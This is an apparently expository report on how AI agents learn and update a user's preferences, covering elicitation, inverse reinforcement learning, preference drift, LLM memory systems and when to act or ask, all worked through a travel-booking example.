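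At the start, each package has an expected value of 0.35, so the safe hotel is the best choice. Suppose the agent asks whether she loves district six, and she says yes. The pair is now either five and six or six and one, and a package for either pair is worth about 0.73, still less than the safe hotel. If she says no, the packages are worth even less. Since neither answer changes the booking, the question has no value by itself, and an agent that looks one question ahead books the safe hotel without asking. But after a "yes", a second question about district five would identify the pair, and the right package is worth 0.95.

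Boutilier's solution treats the whole interview as one decision problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a model of acting step by step when the true state of affairs is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step the agent either makes its final decision or pays the cost of another question. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value of being in a state of belief P is

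V(P) = max { best expected utility of deciding now, max over q of [ −c(q) + Σ Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }

where q is a question, c(q) is its cost, r is a possible answer and P_r is what the agent would believe after hearing it. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes whatever later questions could add. The formula also allows for wrong answers, provided that the agent knows how often they occur.

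Planning several questions ahead takes a lot of computing. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier needed more than three hours of computing in advance, after which the program could pick each question in a few hundredths of a second. However, the program used approximations and often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and he called the results preliminary. His experiments therefore support planning ahead less strongly than the theory does. A designer might get much of the benefit by checking pairs of questions when no single question seems worthwhile.

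### Limiting the worst loss

Both of these methods need a probability for every kind of user, while minimax regret needs only limits on what the user might want. In the flight example, an hour was worth between nothing and $30 to the traveller, and the 3 p.m. flight had the smallest worst-case loss, $52. The agent can choose its questions to reduce that loss.

Suppose the agent asks whether she would pay $8 to land an hour earlier. If she says no, the 9 p.m. flight is certainly best for her. If she says yes, the 3 p.m. flight is at most $12 worse for her than her true favourite. So one question reduces the worst possible loss from $52 to $12. Asking about $15, the midpoint of the range, sounds more natural but guarantees much less, because she could still lose up to $38 after a "no".

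Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared several ways of choosing such questions. One rule picks the question whose less helpful answer reduces the worst-case loss the most, as in the $8 example. It performed badly in a simulated auction because the program often reached a point where every question had a possible answer that would not reduce the worst-case loss. The program stopped after at most five questions, with an average actual loss of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A better rule weights the improvement from each answer by how likely that answer is. With that rule, the average actual loss fell below 0.1 within five questions, although the program needed about twenty to guarantee a loss that small.

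They also ran a test similar to the Lisbon trip, with twenty flights from Toronto to San Francisco. The program had to account for delays, missed connections, the journey to the hotel and the chance of losing the room by arriving late. The travellers were simulated with randomly generated utility functions, and their answers were always correct. When their preferences were fairly similar and the program had rough information about them, it found the best flight within four questions in every run.

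The method also works on larger problems, but needs many more questions. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applied it to generalised additive utilities, which let features such as arrival time and hotel interact. In a car-rental problem with 150 numbers to learn, 80 questions reduced the worst-case loss from 18 percent of the best option's value to under 2 percent. In a real-estate problem, about 120 questions reduced it from 40 percent to under 5 percent.

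The best strategies asked about the currently recommended option or its strongest rivals. Halving the widest remaining range of uncertainty worked less well because it wasted questions on combinations that no company offered. The simulated users again answered accurately, and Boutilier and colleagues deliberately did not consider whether a question might shape the preference it asks about.

Few travellers would answer eighty questions to rent a car. Minimax regret also gives a lot of weight to unusual users. If almost nobody would pay more than $5 to land an hour earlier, the 9 p.m. flight is best for nearly everyone, but an agent using minimax regret still books the 3 p.m. flight to protect the rare person for whom an hour is worth $30. Wang and Boutilier's better rule is a reasonable compromise because it uses probabilities to choose the questions, where a mistake wastes a little time,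 and the worst case to choose the booking.

### Showing options instead of asking about numbers

A traveller may know which of two flights she prefers even if she can't say how much an hour of her time is worth. *Acquiring User Preferences for Personal Agents* (Viappiani, Pu and Faltings, 2002) describes a dialogue that uses such reactions. The agent shows its best guess, and the user might object that she can't leave before three or that she dislikes the airline. The agent then adds these criteria to its model and shows another flight, so she doesn't have to think of every criterion at the start.

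Viappiani and colleagues rank this dialogue as the most accurate way of acquiring preferences, ahead of forms and of methods that learn from past choices. The ranking is their judgement and isn't based on an experiment, but they give a good example of what can go wrong without a conversation. A system might recommend a 5 a.m. flight for a holiday in Greece to someone who often flies early on business. However, the dialogue can take a long time. It also can't do what methods that compare users can, which is to find preferences by noticing that people with similar tastes liked something the user has never considered.

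Showing a user several options at once can shorten the questioning. Viappiani and Boutilier found that, under very general circumstances, the best set of options to recommend is also the best question to ask. A good set contains a favourite for each kind of user the agent thinks likely, so the user's choice shows which kind she is. In the worked case, the agent could ask her to pick between both flights, whereas her pick from five similar nonstops would reveal little.

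A large travel site has too many possible sets of flights to evaluate one by one. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) treat the features of the options as continuous quantities. A program can then improve a question by small adjustments, as it would when training a neural network, instead of checking every set.

### Learning from what the user does

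An agent that learns from behaviour needs an account of how people's choices follow from their preferences. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = e^(βu(a)) / Σ e^(βu(b))

where the sum covers every available option b. Better options are more likely choices, but any option is possible. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost never picks a worse option.

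With β = 0.5, this model gives the 80 and 30 percent in the worked case if the nonstop on the earlier trip was 2.8 points better than the cheap flight for a time-minded traveller and 1.7 points worse for a price-minded one. The same choice would make the agent almost certain that she was time-minded if β were 5, and would teach it nothing if β were 0. How much the agent learns from a choice therefore depends on how carefully it assumes she chooses, which designers often have to guess.

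Many choices make sense only as part of a sequence. Suppose a traveller books an expensive room with free cancellation, watches prices for a week and then switches to a cheaper room. The first booking alone suggests that she doesn't mind paying more, but the whole sequence suggests that she is careful with money. *Inverse reinforcement learning* handles such sequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives points for good results, and looks for behaviour that earns many points. The inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. An agent can do this by proposing reward functions, working out how someone with each one would act, and giving more probability to those that match what the traveller did.

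Several possible sets of preferences can usually explain the same observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this as one of the central difficulties in inferring preferences from behaviour. Sometimes it does no harm, as when two reward functions differ only in that one gives twice as many points for everything. But if every nonstop flight a user has booked left in the morning, the agent can't know whether she likes nonstops or mornings. The two explanations lead to different recommendations as soon as an afternoon nonstop is available. More morning nonstop bookings won't resolve the ambiguity, but asking her one question about an afternoon nonstop probably would.

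In the basic method, the user acts as if nobody were learning from her. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* drops that assumption and treats the user and the agent as players in a game with a shared payoff, which only the user knows at the start. This gives her a reason to teach the agent what she wants. Suppose she cares more about time than price, but today's nonstop is so overpriced that the cheap flight is better even for her, by 1 point. If she takes the cheap flight, the agent may conclude that she cares more about price and book the wrong flight next time, which would lose her 6 points. She does better to buy the nonstop today. The agent has a reason to ask or wait, since she has information it lacks. But if the user doesn't know that she is teaching, the agent can mistake an ordinary booking for a deliberate lesson and learn too much from it.

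### Wants and mistakes

People also make mistakes, and an agent that takes every choice as evidence of a preference will learn the mistakes too. The agent would do better to separate users' preferences from their mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how she turns wants into actions. Suppose a traveller books the nonstop every time. She may want to save time and choose the flight that suits her better, or want to save money and always choose the one that suits her worse. By the scores in the table, these two explanations produce exactly the same bookings. She may also want nothing in particular and book nonstops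 out of habit. All three explanations fit her past bookings and predict the same future ones, so more data of this kind can't distinguish between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest of rival explanations, doesn't favour the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour. "She wants this and pursues it" is no simpler than "she wants the opposite and always fails", and a realistic account of human error is more complicated than either because it has to include many particular biases.

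An agent doesn't have to learn from behaviour alone. We can also assume that travellers generally want to arrive before their meetings, that someone who cancels a booking within a minute probably made an error, and that people overlook fees that appear only on the last screen. With enough such assumptions, the agent can reject the explanation that the traveller always fails and can treat some choices as mistakes. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since the assumptions come from outside the data, but their result is less damaging in practice than it first sounds if the assumptions are right. Asking the traveller what she wants also relies on an assumption, because her answer is behaviour too, and the agent has to suppose that she understands the question and answers honestly.

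*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes models that infer what a person wants from her choices, while allowing for false beliefs and choices that conflict over time. If someone walks to a restaurant that has closed, a program that assumes she has full knowledge has trouble explaining the trip. These models can infer that she likes the restaurant and didn't know it had closed. If she sets out for a healthy meal but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, they can explain this as a temptation she failed to foresee, instead of concluding that she wanted doughnuts all along. In an experiment, people shown the same kinds of choices also explained them by systematic errors of this sort.

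The doughnut case involves *hyperbolic discounting*, in which rewards lose value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A common formula divides a reward by 1 plus its delay in days. Suppose the traveller can fly home at 6 a.m. or sleep in and fly at noon. The early flight saves her money, a reward worth 10 points that arrives a day later, while the extra sleep is worth 6 points that morning. Thirty days before the flight, the savings are worth 10/32, or 0.31, and the sleep 6/31, or 0.19, so she wants the early flight. When the alarm goes off, the sleep is worth 6 and the savings 5, so she wants the noon flight. Under exponential discounting, where each day of delay cuts value by the same percentage, she would never switch.

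Including the right kind of discounting in the model removes one source of error. But Skalse and Abate show that, for people who discount in this way, inverse reinforcement learning still generally can't recover enough about the reward function to identify the best course of action for them. The agent needs other evidence or a judgement about which of the traveller's conflicting choices to honour. A designer can favour her plans over her early-morning impulses, but should recognise that this is a decision about her interests that can't be settled by collecting more booking data.

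### Open questions, edits and written rules

The older methods need someone to list the attributes and possible preferences in advance, while language models can work with whatever the user says. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the agent infers from behaviour or context. Explicit preferences are more informative but scarce, so many systems combine the two, often in a written profile that the model reads before it acts.

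One approach is to ask open-ended questions. An agent using GATE, a method from 2025, might ask a traveller "What makes a work trip go well for you?" and consult the whole conversation when making later decisions. The answers can reveal circumstances that no designer thought to list, such as a child or a bad back. But the model has to infer the traveller's preferences from the transcript each time, and may reach different conclusions.

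An agent can also learn from the user's corrections. CIPHER, a method from 2024, infers a preference that would explain the user's edits to the agent's output. Suppose the agent drafts an itinerary with a 7 a.m. flight home, and the traveller changes it to 11 a.m. The agent might record "avoids early departures" and apply this to the next draft. An edit is good evidence because the traveller has chosen between two specific options and made some effort to change the draft, which suggests that the difference matters to her.

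Edits are as ambiguous as other behaviour. A user who changes a draft itinerary to a later flight may want the hotel breakfast, or she may have a son who is hard to wake. If she leaves the draft alone, the agent learns only that no change seemed worth the trouble. A draft is quick to edit, but a paid ticket may be impossible to change, so an agent that books travel should collect edits on drafts before it spends any money.

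*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns a conversation with the user into a short list of written rules. CLIPR starts with sample requests that have several acceptable answers. It uses a language model to find features on which the options differ and that the user hasn't yet discussed, generate questions about them, and then write the rules. If the agent's accuracy later drops unexpectedly, CLIPR can question the user again and revise the rules, but it accepts a revision only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions already handled.

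They compared it with other methods on three sets of household and robot tasks. The figures are the percentage of decisions that matched the user's preference, averaged over several language models:

| Method | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR: questions turned into rules | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |
| CIPHER: edits (better of two versions) | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| GATE: open questions | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
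| Examples with the right answers | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

All three interactive methods beat having no information, so even a short exchange with the user seems to help. CLIPR's lead over the others is less certain because results varied widely between language models. On Housekeep, it beat CIPHER by only 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of 15, and was wrong more than half the time. Its clearer advantage is that it used up to 96 percent fewer language model calls than methods that learn from continual feedback. In a separate study with 30 people, it again outperformed the alternatives, and participants rated it as requiring less effort than giving continual feedback.

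Written rules are easy to reuse for a new task or with a new model. Hyk and Saisubramanian report that rules written by one language model worked with other models, with little loss of accuracy, and also helped in situations unlike the original samples. A user can also read and correct written rules, which she can't do with a set of 150 numbers.

But the rules can lose detail. In the user study, one participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., and the system changed this to "after lunch". He also said that he liked sweet things but was on a diet, so he preferred fruit to chips. The resulting rule favoured healthier snacks and did not mention sweetness. A travel-booking agent would make the same kind of error if it turned "no flights before nine with my son" into "avoid early flights", which would affect every business trip the user took alone.

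CLIPR also stops asking questions when the language model rates the user's answers as sufficient, whereas Chajewska and colleagues' program stops when the expected loss is small. CLIPR's rule doesn't limit how much the user could still lose. Its revisions also depend on the user accepting or correcting every decision. Hyk and Saisubramanian simulated this feedback with stored answers in the comparison above. A booking agent would get little of it, because most people rarely travel.

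## Methods for keeping a user model up to date

A traveller has booked aisle seats for years, but this week she books a window seat. Her agent has to decide what, if anything, to change in its user model. The choice may be noise, a response to a new situation or a real change in preference, or the ticket may be a present for her mother.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What to do with the user model |
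|---|---|---|
| Noise | She changes the seat within minutes, or goes back to the aisle on the next similar flight | Leave it alone |
| A different situation | She picks the window only on overnight flights, or no aisle seats were left | Keep the aisle preference and, if the pattern repeats, add a condition |
| A gift | The passenger has another name | Keep the booking out of her model |
| A lasting change | She keeps choosing the window on daytime flights with free aisle seats | Replace the old preference |

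The seat choice itself contains little of this evidence. If the agent stores only "window", it loses the passenger's name, the departure time and the list of free seats, and no later calculation can recover them.

### Averages that forget

The simplest way to let a model change is to give recent choices more influence. A *sliding window* averages the last few choices and ignores the rest. *Exponential averaging* keeps every choice but reduces its influence each time a new one arrives:

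new estimate = β × old estimate + (1 − β) × new choice

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the past. If a window seat counts as 1 and an aisle seat as 0, the estimate is roughly how often the agent expects her to choose the window. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces the method to a 1959 paper by Roberts on detecting shifts in the average of a process.

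Suppose the estimate is 0 and the traveller really has switched to window seats. With β = 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 after her first three window seats and doesn't pass 0.5 until the seventh (1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52). If she takes four trips a year and chooses one seat per trip, those seven choices take nearly two years. With β = 0.5, the estimate reaches 0.5 after one choice and 0.75 after two.

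But a low β gives mistakes too much weight. With β = 0.5, one slip of the finger moves the estimate from 0 to 0.5, which leaves the agent no basis for choosing a seat. If the random errors in her choices are independent and equally large, the variance they cause in the estimate settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the variance of a single choice. That is about 0.05 for β = 0.9 and 0.33 for β = 0.5. Raising β therefore makes the estimate steadier but slower to adjust when her preferences change.

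Sliding windows have the same trade-off. By a rule in *EWMACHART Statement*, a page in SAS's statistical software manual, a window of w choices is as noisy as an exponential average with 1 − β = 2/(w + 1). So β = 0.9 corresponds to a window of 19 choices, and β = 0.5 to a window of three. The 19-choice window takes ten new choices to move more than halfway to the new preference, compared with seven for the exponential average. After 19 new choices, the aisle seats have no weight in the window, but they still have about 14 percent of the weight in the exponential average.

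Researchers have studied both methods on *bandit problems*, in which a program repeatedly picks among options whose payoffs it has to learn. For payoffs that change abruptly, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that both methods come close to the best worst-case performance any method could achieve. It also proves that if a method learns very fast when payoffs stay the same, its losses when they change can grow almost in proportion to the number of choices the program makes. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), the window did slightly better in experiments. A program that uses a window can also discard older data.

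For payoffs of at most 1, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) sets the weight on past evidence to 1 − ¼√(expected changes/choices). Twenty expected changes in 500 choices give a weight of 0.95, and ten in 2,500 give 0.984. A person who books four trips a year would take 125 years to make 500 choices, so a travel-booking agent would have to base the weight on other users' data or guess.

Giving old data less weight can also make a user model less accurate. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied more than 100 million film ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave over six years. He tried reducing the weight of older ratings at many exponential rates. Predictions improved as the decay got weaker, and were best with none. The customers' tastes did change, but much of each person's old taste persisted, and there was too little data per person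 to discount the older ratings. Old ratings also helped show which films appeal to the same people, a benefit that an agent with only one user's records wouldn't get.

Koren instead modeled how each customer changed over the whole period and removed only the temporary effects. For example, a customer whose taste hasn't changed might now give three stars to a film she dislikes, when she used to give three stars to one she felt neutral about. He also noted that household members share accounts, so ratings entered close together probably come from the same person. An agent could likewise assume that the same person probably chose all the seats booked in one sitting.

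### Sudden changes and slow drift

An average blends old and new preferences even when the user has switched completely. *Change-point detection* instead estimates when the last switch happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. When a new choice arrives, the program takes four steps:

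1. For each run length, calculate how likely the new choice was, using only the choices in that run.
2. Multiply each run length's probability by that likelihood. Then move a share H of the result to "a change has just happened" and leave the rest with "the run continues".
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Predict the next choice by averaging the predictions from all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

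H is the *hazard rate*, the chance of a change at any step. Suppose it is 0.04, or an average of one change in 25 choices, and the traveller books a window seat after ten aisle seats. For simplicity, the agent compares only two explanations, that her preference has not changed or that it changed just before this booking. It estimates the chance of a window seat as (w + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier choices in the run and w is the number of those that were window seats. This gives 1/12 if the old run continues and 1/2 if a new one has begun. The explanations have weights of 0.96 × 1/12 = 0.08 and 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.02, so the probability of a change is 0.02/(0.08 + 0.02), or 20 percent.

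A second window seat raises the probability that her preference has changed to 52 percent, and a third raises it to 79 percent. If she goes back to the aisle after the first window seat, it falls to 9 percent. After three window seats, the agent expects another with a probability of about 69 percent, while the exponential average with β = 0.9 gives 27 percent. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that detectors that rely on likelihood ratios can raise a false alarm after one outlier.

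Adams and MacKay demonstrated their method on 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, three years of daily stock returns, and the dates of coal-mine explosions over more than a century. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the measurements jumped. They set the expected gap between changes to 250 observations for the well and the stocks, far more observations than a travel agent will collect. The method assumes that data from before a change are no help in predicting what comes after. This may hold for rock layers, but people often go back to an old preference.

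Other preferences drift. Suppose the traveller earns a little more each year and gradually becomes willing to pay more to save an hour. A *hidden-state model* treats her preference as a quantity that the agent can't observe directly and that moves between observations. The best-known example, the Kalman filter, moves the estimate part of the way towards each new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate), where K = P/(P + R)

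P is the variance of the agent's uncertainty just before the observation, and R is the variance of the observation's noise. As Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025) point out in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, this corresponds to exponential averaging when K is about 1 − β. But in a hidden-state model K can change. Suppose the agent thinks an hour is worth $20 to her, and a new booking suggests $30, with R = 36. If she travelled last week and P is 4, K is 0.1 and the estimate rises to $21. If P grows by 4 every three months, it reaches 36 after two years without a trip. K is then 0.5, and the same booking raises the estimate to $25.

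Change-point models do better than averaging when changes are rare and sharp, such as when a traveller has a baby, provided the agent sees enough choices before and after the change. Drift models do better when the preference moves slowly and the evidence arrives irregularly or varies in quality. Both need an assumption about how often or how fast people change, and a few bookings aren't enough to check it. When the agent has little basis for the assumption, a plain average is a reasonable choice. All of these methods try to predict the user's next choice, but whether her newest wish should prevail over an older one is a moral question that prediction can't settle.

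None of these methods can distinguish a gift from something the user buys for herself. If she buys three plane tickets for her mother, the change-point model indicates that her own taste has probably changed, unless the agent has recorded who was flying.

### What language-model agents remember

A language model can use that kind of context if the agent has stored it. The simplest method is to keep everything the user said and did. Early systems often did this, according to Xu and colleagues, but the repetition made it hard to find what mattered about the user. Most newer systems store summaries or extracted facts, which are quicker to read but can lose detail, as CLIPR's written rules did.

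Summaries also need to be kept up to date. In Mem0, a widely used system, a language model decides for each new item whether to add it, update an existing entry, delete one or do nothing. If it replaces "prefers aisle seats" with "prefers window seats", the agent loses the history it would need to recognise a brief exception. If it keeps both, the agent has two contradictory entries and nothing to show which one is current. Some systems date their entries or mark outdated ones as inactive instead of deleting them. Xu and colleagues warn that stores can also fill up with statements that a model made up while summarising.

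An agent can avoid some of these problems by storing each belief about the user with the strength of its evidence, the situations it applies to, and a date or status. For the traveller, it might store "prefers aisle seats; eleven bookings; daytime flights; current" and "may prefer window seats; one booking; overnight flights; current". These entries don't conflict because they apply to different flights, and the weaker one is easy to revise.

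### Two averages in a prompt

Sun, Zhang and Zeng applied averaging to language-model agents. Their preference-aware memory update, PAMU, tracks five features of conversational style: tone, emotional tone, length, formality and information density. After each turn, it measures the features and updates two averages of each, a sliding window that reacts quickly and an exponential average that reacts slowly. It combines them as

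λ × window average + (1 − λ) × exponential average

and adds the result to the model's prompt as a plain instruction, such as a request for a humorous tone and a brief answer. The value of λ adapts to the data.

PAMU also uses the gap between the two averages to detect a change in preferences. It divides the gap by a measure of how much the averages normally vary, and if the result exceeds a set threshold, the system can rewrite the prompt or reorganise its memory. In the seat example, after three window seats in a row, the average over the last three choices is 1 and the exponential average with β = 0.9 is 0.27, a gap of 0.73. After a single window seat, the averages are 0.33 and 0.10, a gap of 0.23.

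Sun, Zhang and Zeng added PAMU to four existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of 50 long conversations with questions about their content. The clearest gains were on questions about time. With a small Llama model and A-MEM, the strongest of the four systems, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, rose from 17.6 to 23.2. On questions that needed information from only one session, the score barely changed for most systems, and on questions that combined several sessions, one system's score fell.

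It isn't clear that tracking changes in users' preferences caused these gains. The questions have factual answers, which don't depend on the tone a user likes. Three of the four systems kept more than half of their improvement on questions about time when a fixed profile, averaged over the first five turns, replaced the changing one. Removing either of the two averages brought A-MEM's score below its score without PAMU, which is hard to explain if each average is useful alone.

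In a separate demonstration, a user asked for something short and funny, then mentioned a serious task and wanted more detail. PAMU detected the change at that turn. Human raters scored the reply's fit at 4.5 out of 5 with PAMU and 2.2 without it. The demonstration used only one conversation, which the researchers wrote to include such a change. The user's words suggest that her situation had changed, and she may want jokes again once the task is done, but PAMU cannot record that a preference depends on the situation. It also measures length and information density from the assistant's own replies, so an agent that writes too much could wrongly infer that its user likes long answers. PAMU does not track what users want to buy or book.

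### Beliefs with evidence, scope and status

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose memory holds separate records rather than averages. The name comes from *habitus*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for lasting but revisable dispositions. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status (active, superseded or retracted). If a user wants oat milk in one delivery only, the record's scope keeps that preference from affecting later orders.

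The design starts from the hidden-state idea, written for any kind of preference:

new belief(z) ∝ P(observation | z) × Σ P(z | z′) × old belief(z′)

where z is a possible current state of the user's preferences and the sum covers every possible earlier state z′. The sum allows for the preference having moved, and the other factor accounts for the new evidence. Lu and colleagues use this only as a guide to what the memory should contain. The system calculates no probabilities and expresses strength through the evidence it cites, so the agent has to judge how much one booking is worth against eleven.

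HabitusMem works in four steps:

1. It keeps the raw log of what the user said and did.
2. When a request arrives, it selects as much of the log as fits within a limit.
3. A language model called the writer reads this selection and the request, and writes only the beliefs that matter for the request.
4. A separate, much larger model acts on the request and those beliefs, without seeing the log.

Lu and colleagues trained a model that writes a new memory of the user whenever the log or the request changes, so an error in one summary doesn't carry over into the next. The memory should include only what is relevant to the request. If the user asks for a train ticket, for example, it should leave out her interest in gardening, even if there is good evidence for it. The training data consisted of histories of 799 personas, with examples of four tasks: writing beliefs from a log, revising old beliefs,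 selecting the beliefs relevant to a question, and selecting the exact details needed for an action, such as a size or an address.

They tested the system on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2, which include changed preferences and requests to forget, and on 771 tasks from VitaBench 2.0, where an agent uses tools to arrange deliveries, visits to shops and travel. In VitaBench, a language model played the user and scored the results, and the agent tried each task four times. With a Qwen model as the agent, the results were:

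| What the agent received | Questions answered correctly (%) | Average task score (out of 100) | Tasks completed in all four tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Rewritten summary | 48.4 | 31.4 | 7.0 |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.0 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7 | 32.9 | 13.1 |
| Full history | 56.9 | 33.8 | 13.0 |

HabitusMem beat the other compact memories on all three measures, including when the agent was a DeepSeek model. An agent with the full history still answered more questions correctly, but it had to read about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 500 for HabitusMem. Even the best result in the last column means that the agent failed at least once on 87 percent of tasks, which matters if it spends money. Better memory alone wouldn't fix this, because the Qwen agent completed only 11.9 percent of tasks in all four tries even when it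 was given a profile of the user's true preferences.

Most of the gain in question-answering accuracy came from writing the memory for a particular request. When Lu and colleagues withheld the request from the memory writer, accuracy fell to 40.0 percent, lower than with no memory. Training the writer on examples of revising old beliefs made little difference. Without those examples, accuracy rose slightly with Qwen, to 54.4 percent, and fell slightly with DeepSeek. The evidence, scope and status fields raised accuracy on the questions by 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with DeepSeek. But with Qwen, a version that wrote plain notes completed 17.3 percent of tasks in all four tries, compared with 13.1 percent for the version with the fields, though its average score was slightly lower.

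A smaller test of 90 constructed cases shows where the fields help. When a newer preference had replaced an older one, both agents, Qwen and DeepSeek, chose correctly in nine cases out of ten. When the user was alone and a preference applied only with her partner, Qwen was right every time, but DeepSeek in only two cases out of ten. When a user had withdrawn a preference, the writer marked it as retracted in all ten cases, but Qwen followed the retraction once and DeepSeek twice, so an agent may fail to follow a correct record.

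The test also included gifts. A user says she has got into jasmine tea, later buys some for her sister's birthday, and then asks what to buy for herself. The answer key marks jasmine tea as wrong, and Qwen failed all ten cases of this kind while DeepSeek passed one. The memories recorded that the tea was a gift, but she had already said she liked it, so suggesting it seems reasonable. The score is therefore weak evidence that agents confuse gifts with the user's own taste.

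A more serious limitation is that HabitusMem keeps only the beginning of each history for the PersonaMem questions, so the writer may never receive evidence of a preference that changed late. Writing a memory also takes about 17 seconds on one graphics processor. Lu and colleagues trained each version of the writer only once, so some of the small differences between versions may be due to chance.

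### What the user can change

Xu and colleagues call for memory that users can control. At a minimum, the traveller should be able to see her agent's model of her. HabitusMem writes its records in plain words, but only for one request at a time, so she would have no permanent list to inspect unless a designer added a general view.

A user may change an entry in the agent's model of her for several reasons. Lu and colleagues distinguish a correction ("that ticket was for my mother"), which changes the agent's record of what happened, from an update ("I like window seats now"), which changes its estimate of what she wants today. She may also want the agent to stop using a fact that is still true. A single "edit" button would not record which of the three she meant. After a correction, the agent should reconsider whatever it inferred from that ticket, whereas after an update, the old bookings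 are still accurate evidence of what she used to want.

If a user asks an agent to forget something and it deletes the belief but keeps the conversation the belief came from, a system like HabitusMem can infer the same belief again at the next request. Deleting the conversation too solves this, but the agent may then relearn the fact from new behaviour and bring up a subject the user had asked it to drop. HabitusMem therefore keeps a record marked as retracted. In one PersonaMem case, a user asked the assistant to forget that she preferred modernist to colonial architecture. Three of the four possible answers to a later question referred to that preference in different words, and the agent could reject them because the retracted record named it. Such a record may be acceptable for architecture, but someone who asks an agent to forget a pregnancy would probably object to a permanent note about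 it. For sensitive subjects, the record could name only the topic, as the retraction examples in HabitusMem's training data do, or the agent could delete everything and accept the risk of raising the subject again.

Some entries should expire automatically. "Travelling with her son" should lapse when the Lisbon trip ends, and "needs an aisle seat because of a broken leg" after a couple of months. A general liking for aisle seats has no natural end date. When such an entry gets old, the agent can lower its confidence in the entry, as the Kalman filter does, and ask her to confirm the preference the next time she books a flight.

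## Design analysis: when an agent should act, ask or hand the decision back

Finding out whether the traveller cared more about time or price was worth about 1.9 points to her. If interrupting her would lose her fewer points than that, the agent should ask. Otherwise, it should book the nonstop. The agent should weigh gains and losses the same way when it doubts whether she wants a booking at all, when she may not reply, and when she may reply carelessly.

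### The threshold for acting

In 1999 a Microsoft researcher, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, analysed an agent that can perform a service its user may or may not want. There are four possible outcomes, each with its own utility:

| | She wants the booking | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books | a | b |
| The agent does nothing | c | d |

If p is the probability that she wants the booking, making it has an expected utility of pa + (1 − p)b, and doing nothing has pc + (1 − p)d. Booking is better when p(a − c) is greater than (1 − p)(d − b), which means when p is above the threshold

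p* = (d − b) / [(d − b) + (a − c)]

Here d − b is her loss from an unwanted booking and a − c is her gain from a wanted one. Suppose doing nothing counts as 0 and a wanted booking gains her 10 points. If the booking is refundable, an unwanted one loses her 20 points in fees and trouble, so the agent should book when the probability that she wants it is above 20/(10 + 20), or 2/3. If the booking is non-refundable, an unwanted one loses her 90 points, and the threshold rises to 90/(10 + 90), or 0.9. An agent that is 80 percent sure she wants the booking should therefore make it if it is refundable, but not otherwise.

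Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on the circumstances. If a user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action bothers her more, so the agent needs to be surer. If she is in a hurry, doing nothing is worse. Suppose the last seat is about to sell and the traveller would lose 10 points by missing it. The threshold for the non-refundable booking then falls from 0.9 to 90/110, or about 0.82.

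The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent that estimates a 95 percent chance of being right but is right only 85 percent of the time would pass the 0.9 threshold on every non-refundable booking and lose an average of 5 points on each. The designer also has to define a right booking. When several hotels would suit the traveller, p should be the chance that the chosen one is acceptable, because an agent that used the chance of having found her favourite would hardly ever act.

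### Asking as a third option

Suppose being asked a question lowers the traveller's utility by 1 point and she always answers correctly. Asking then gives her 9 points if she wants the booking and −1 if she doesn't, an expected utility of 10p − 1. This is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1. Booking without asking is better than asking only when p is above 0.95 for the refundable booking, or about 0.99 for the non-refundable one. Each booking now has two thresholds, and the agent should ask when p is between them.

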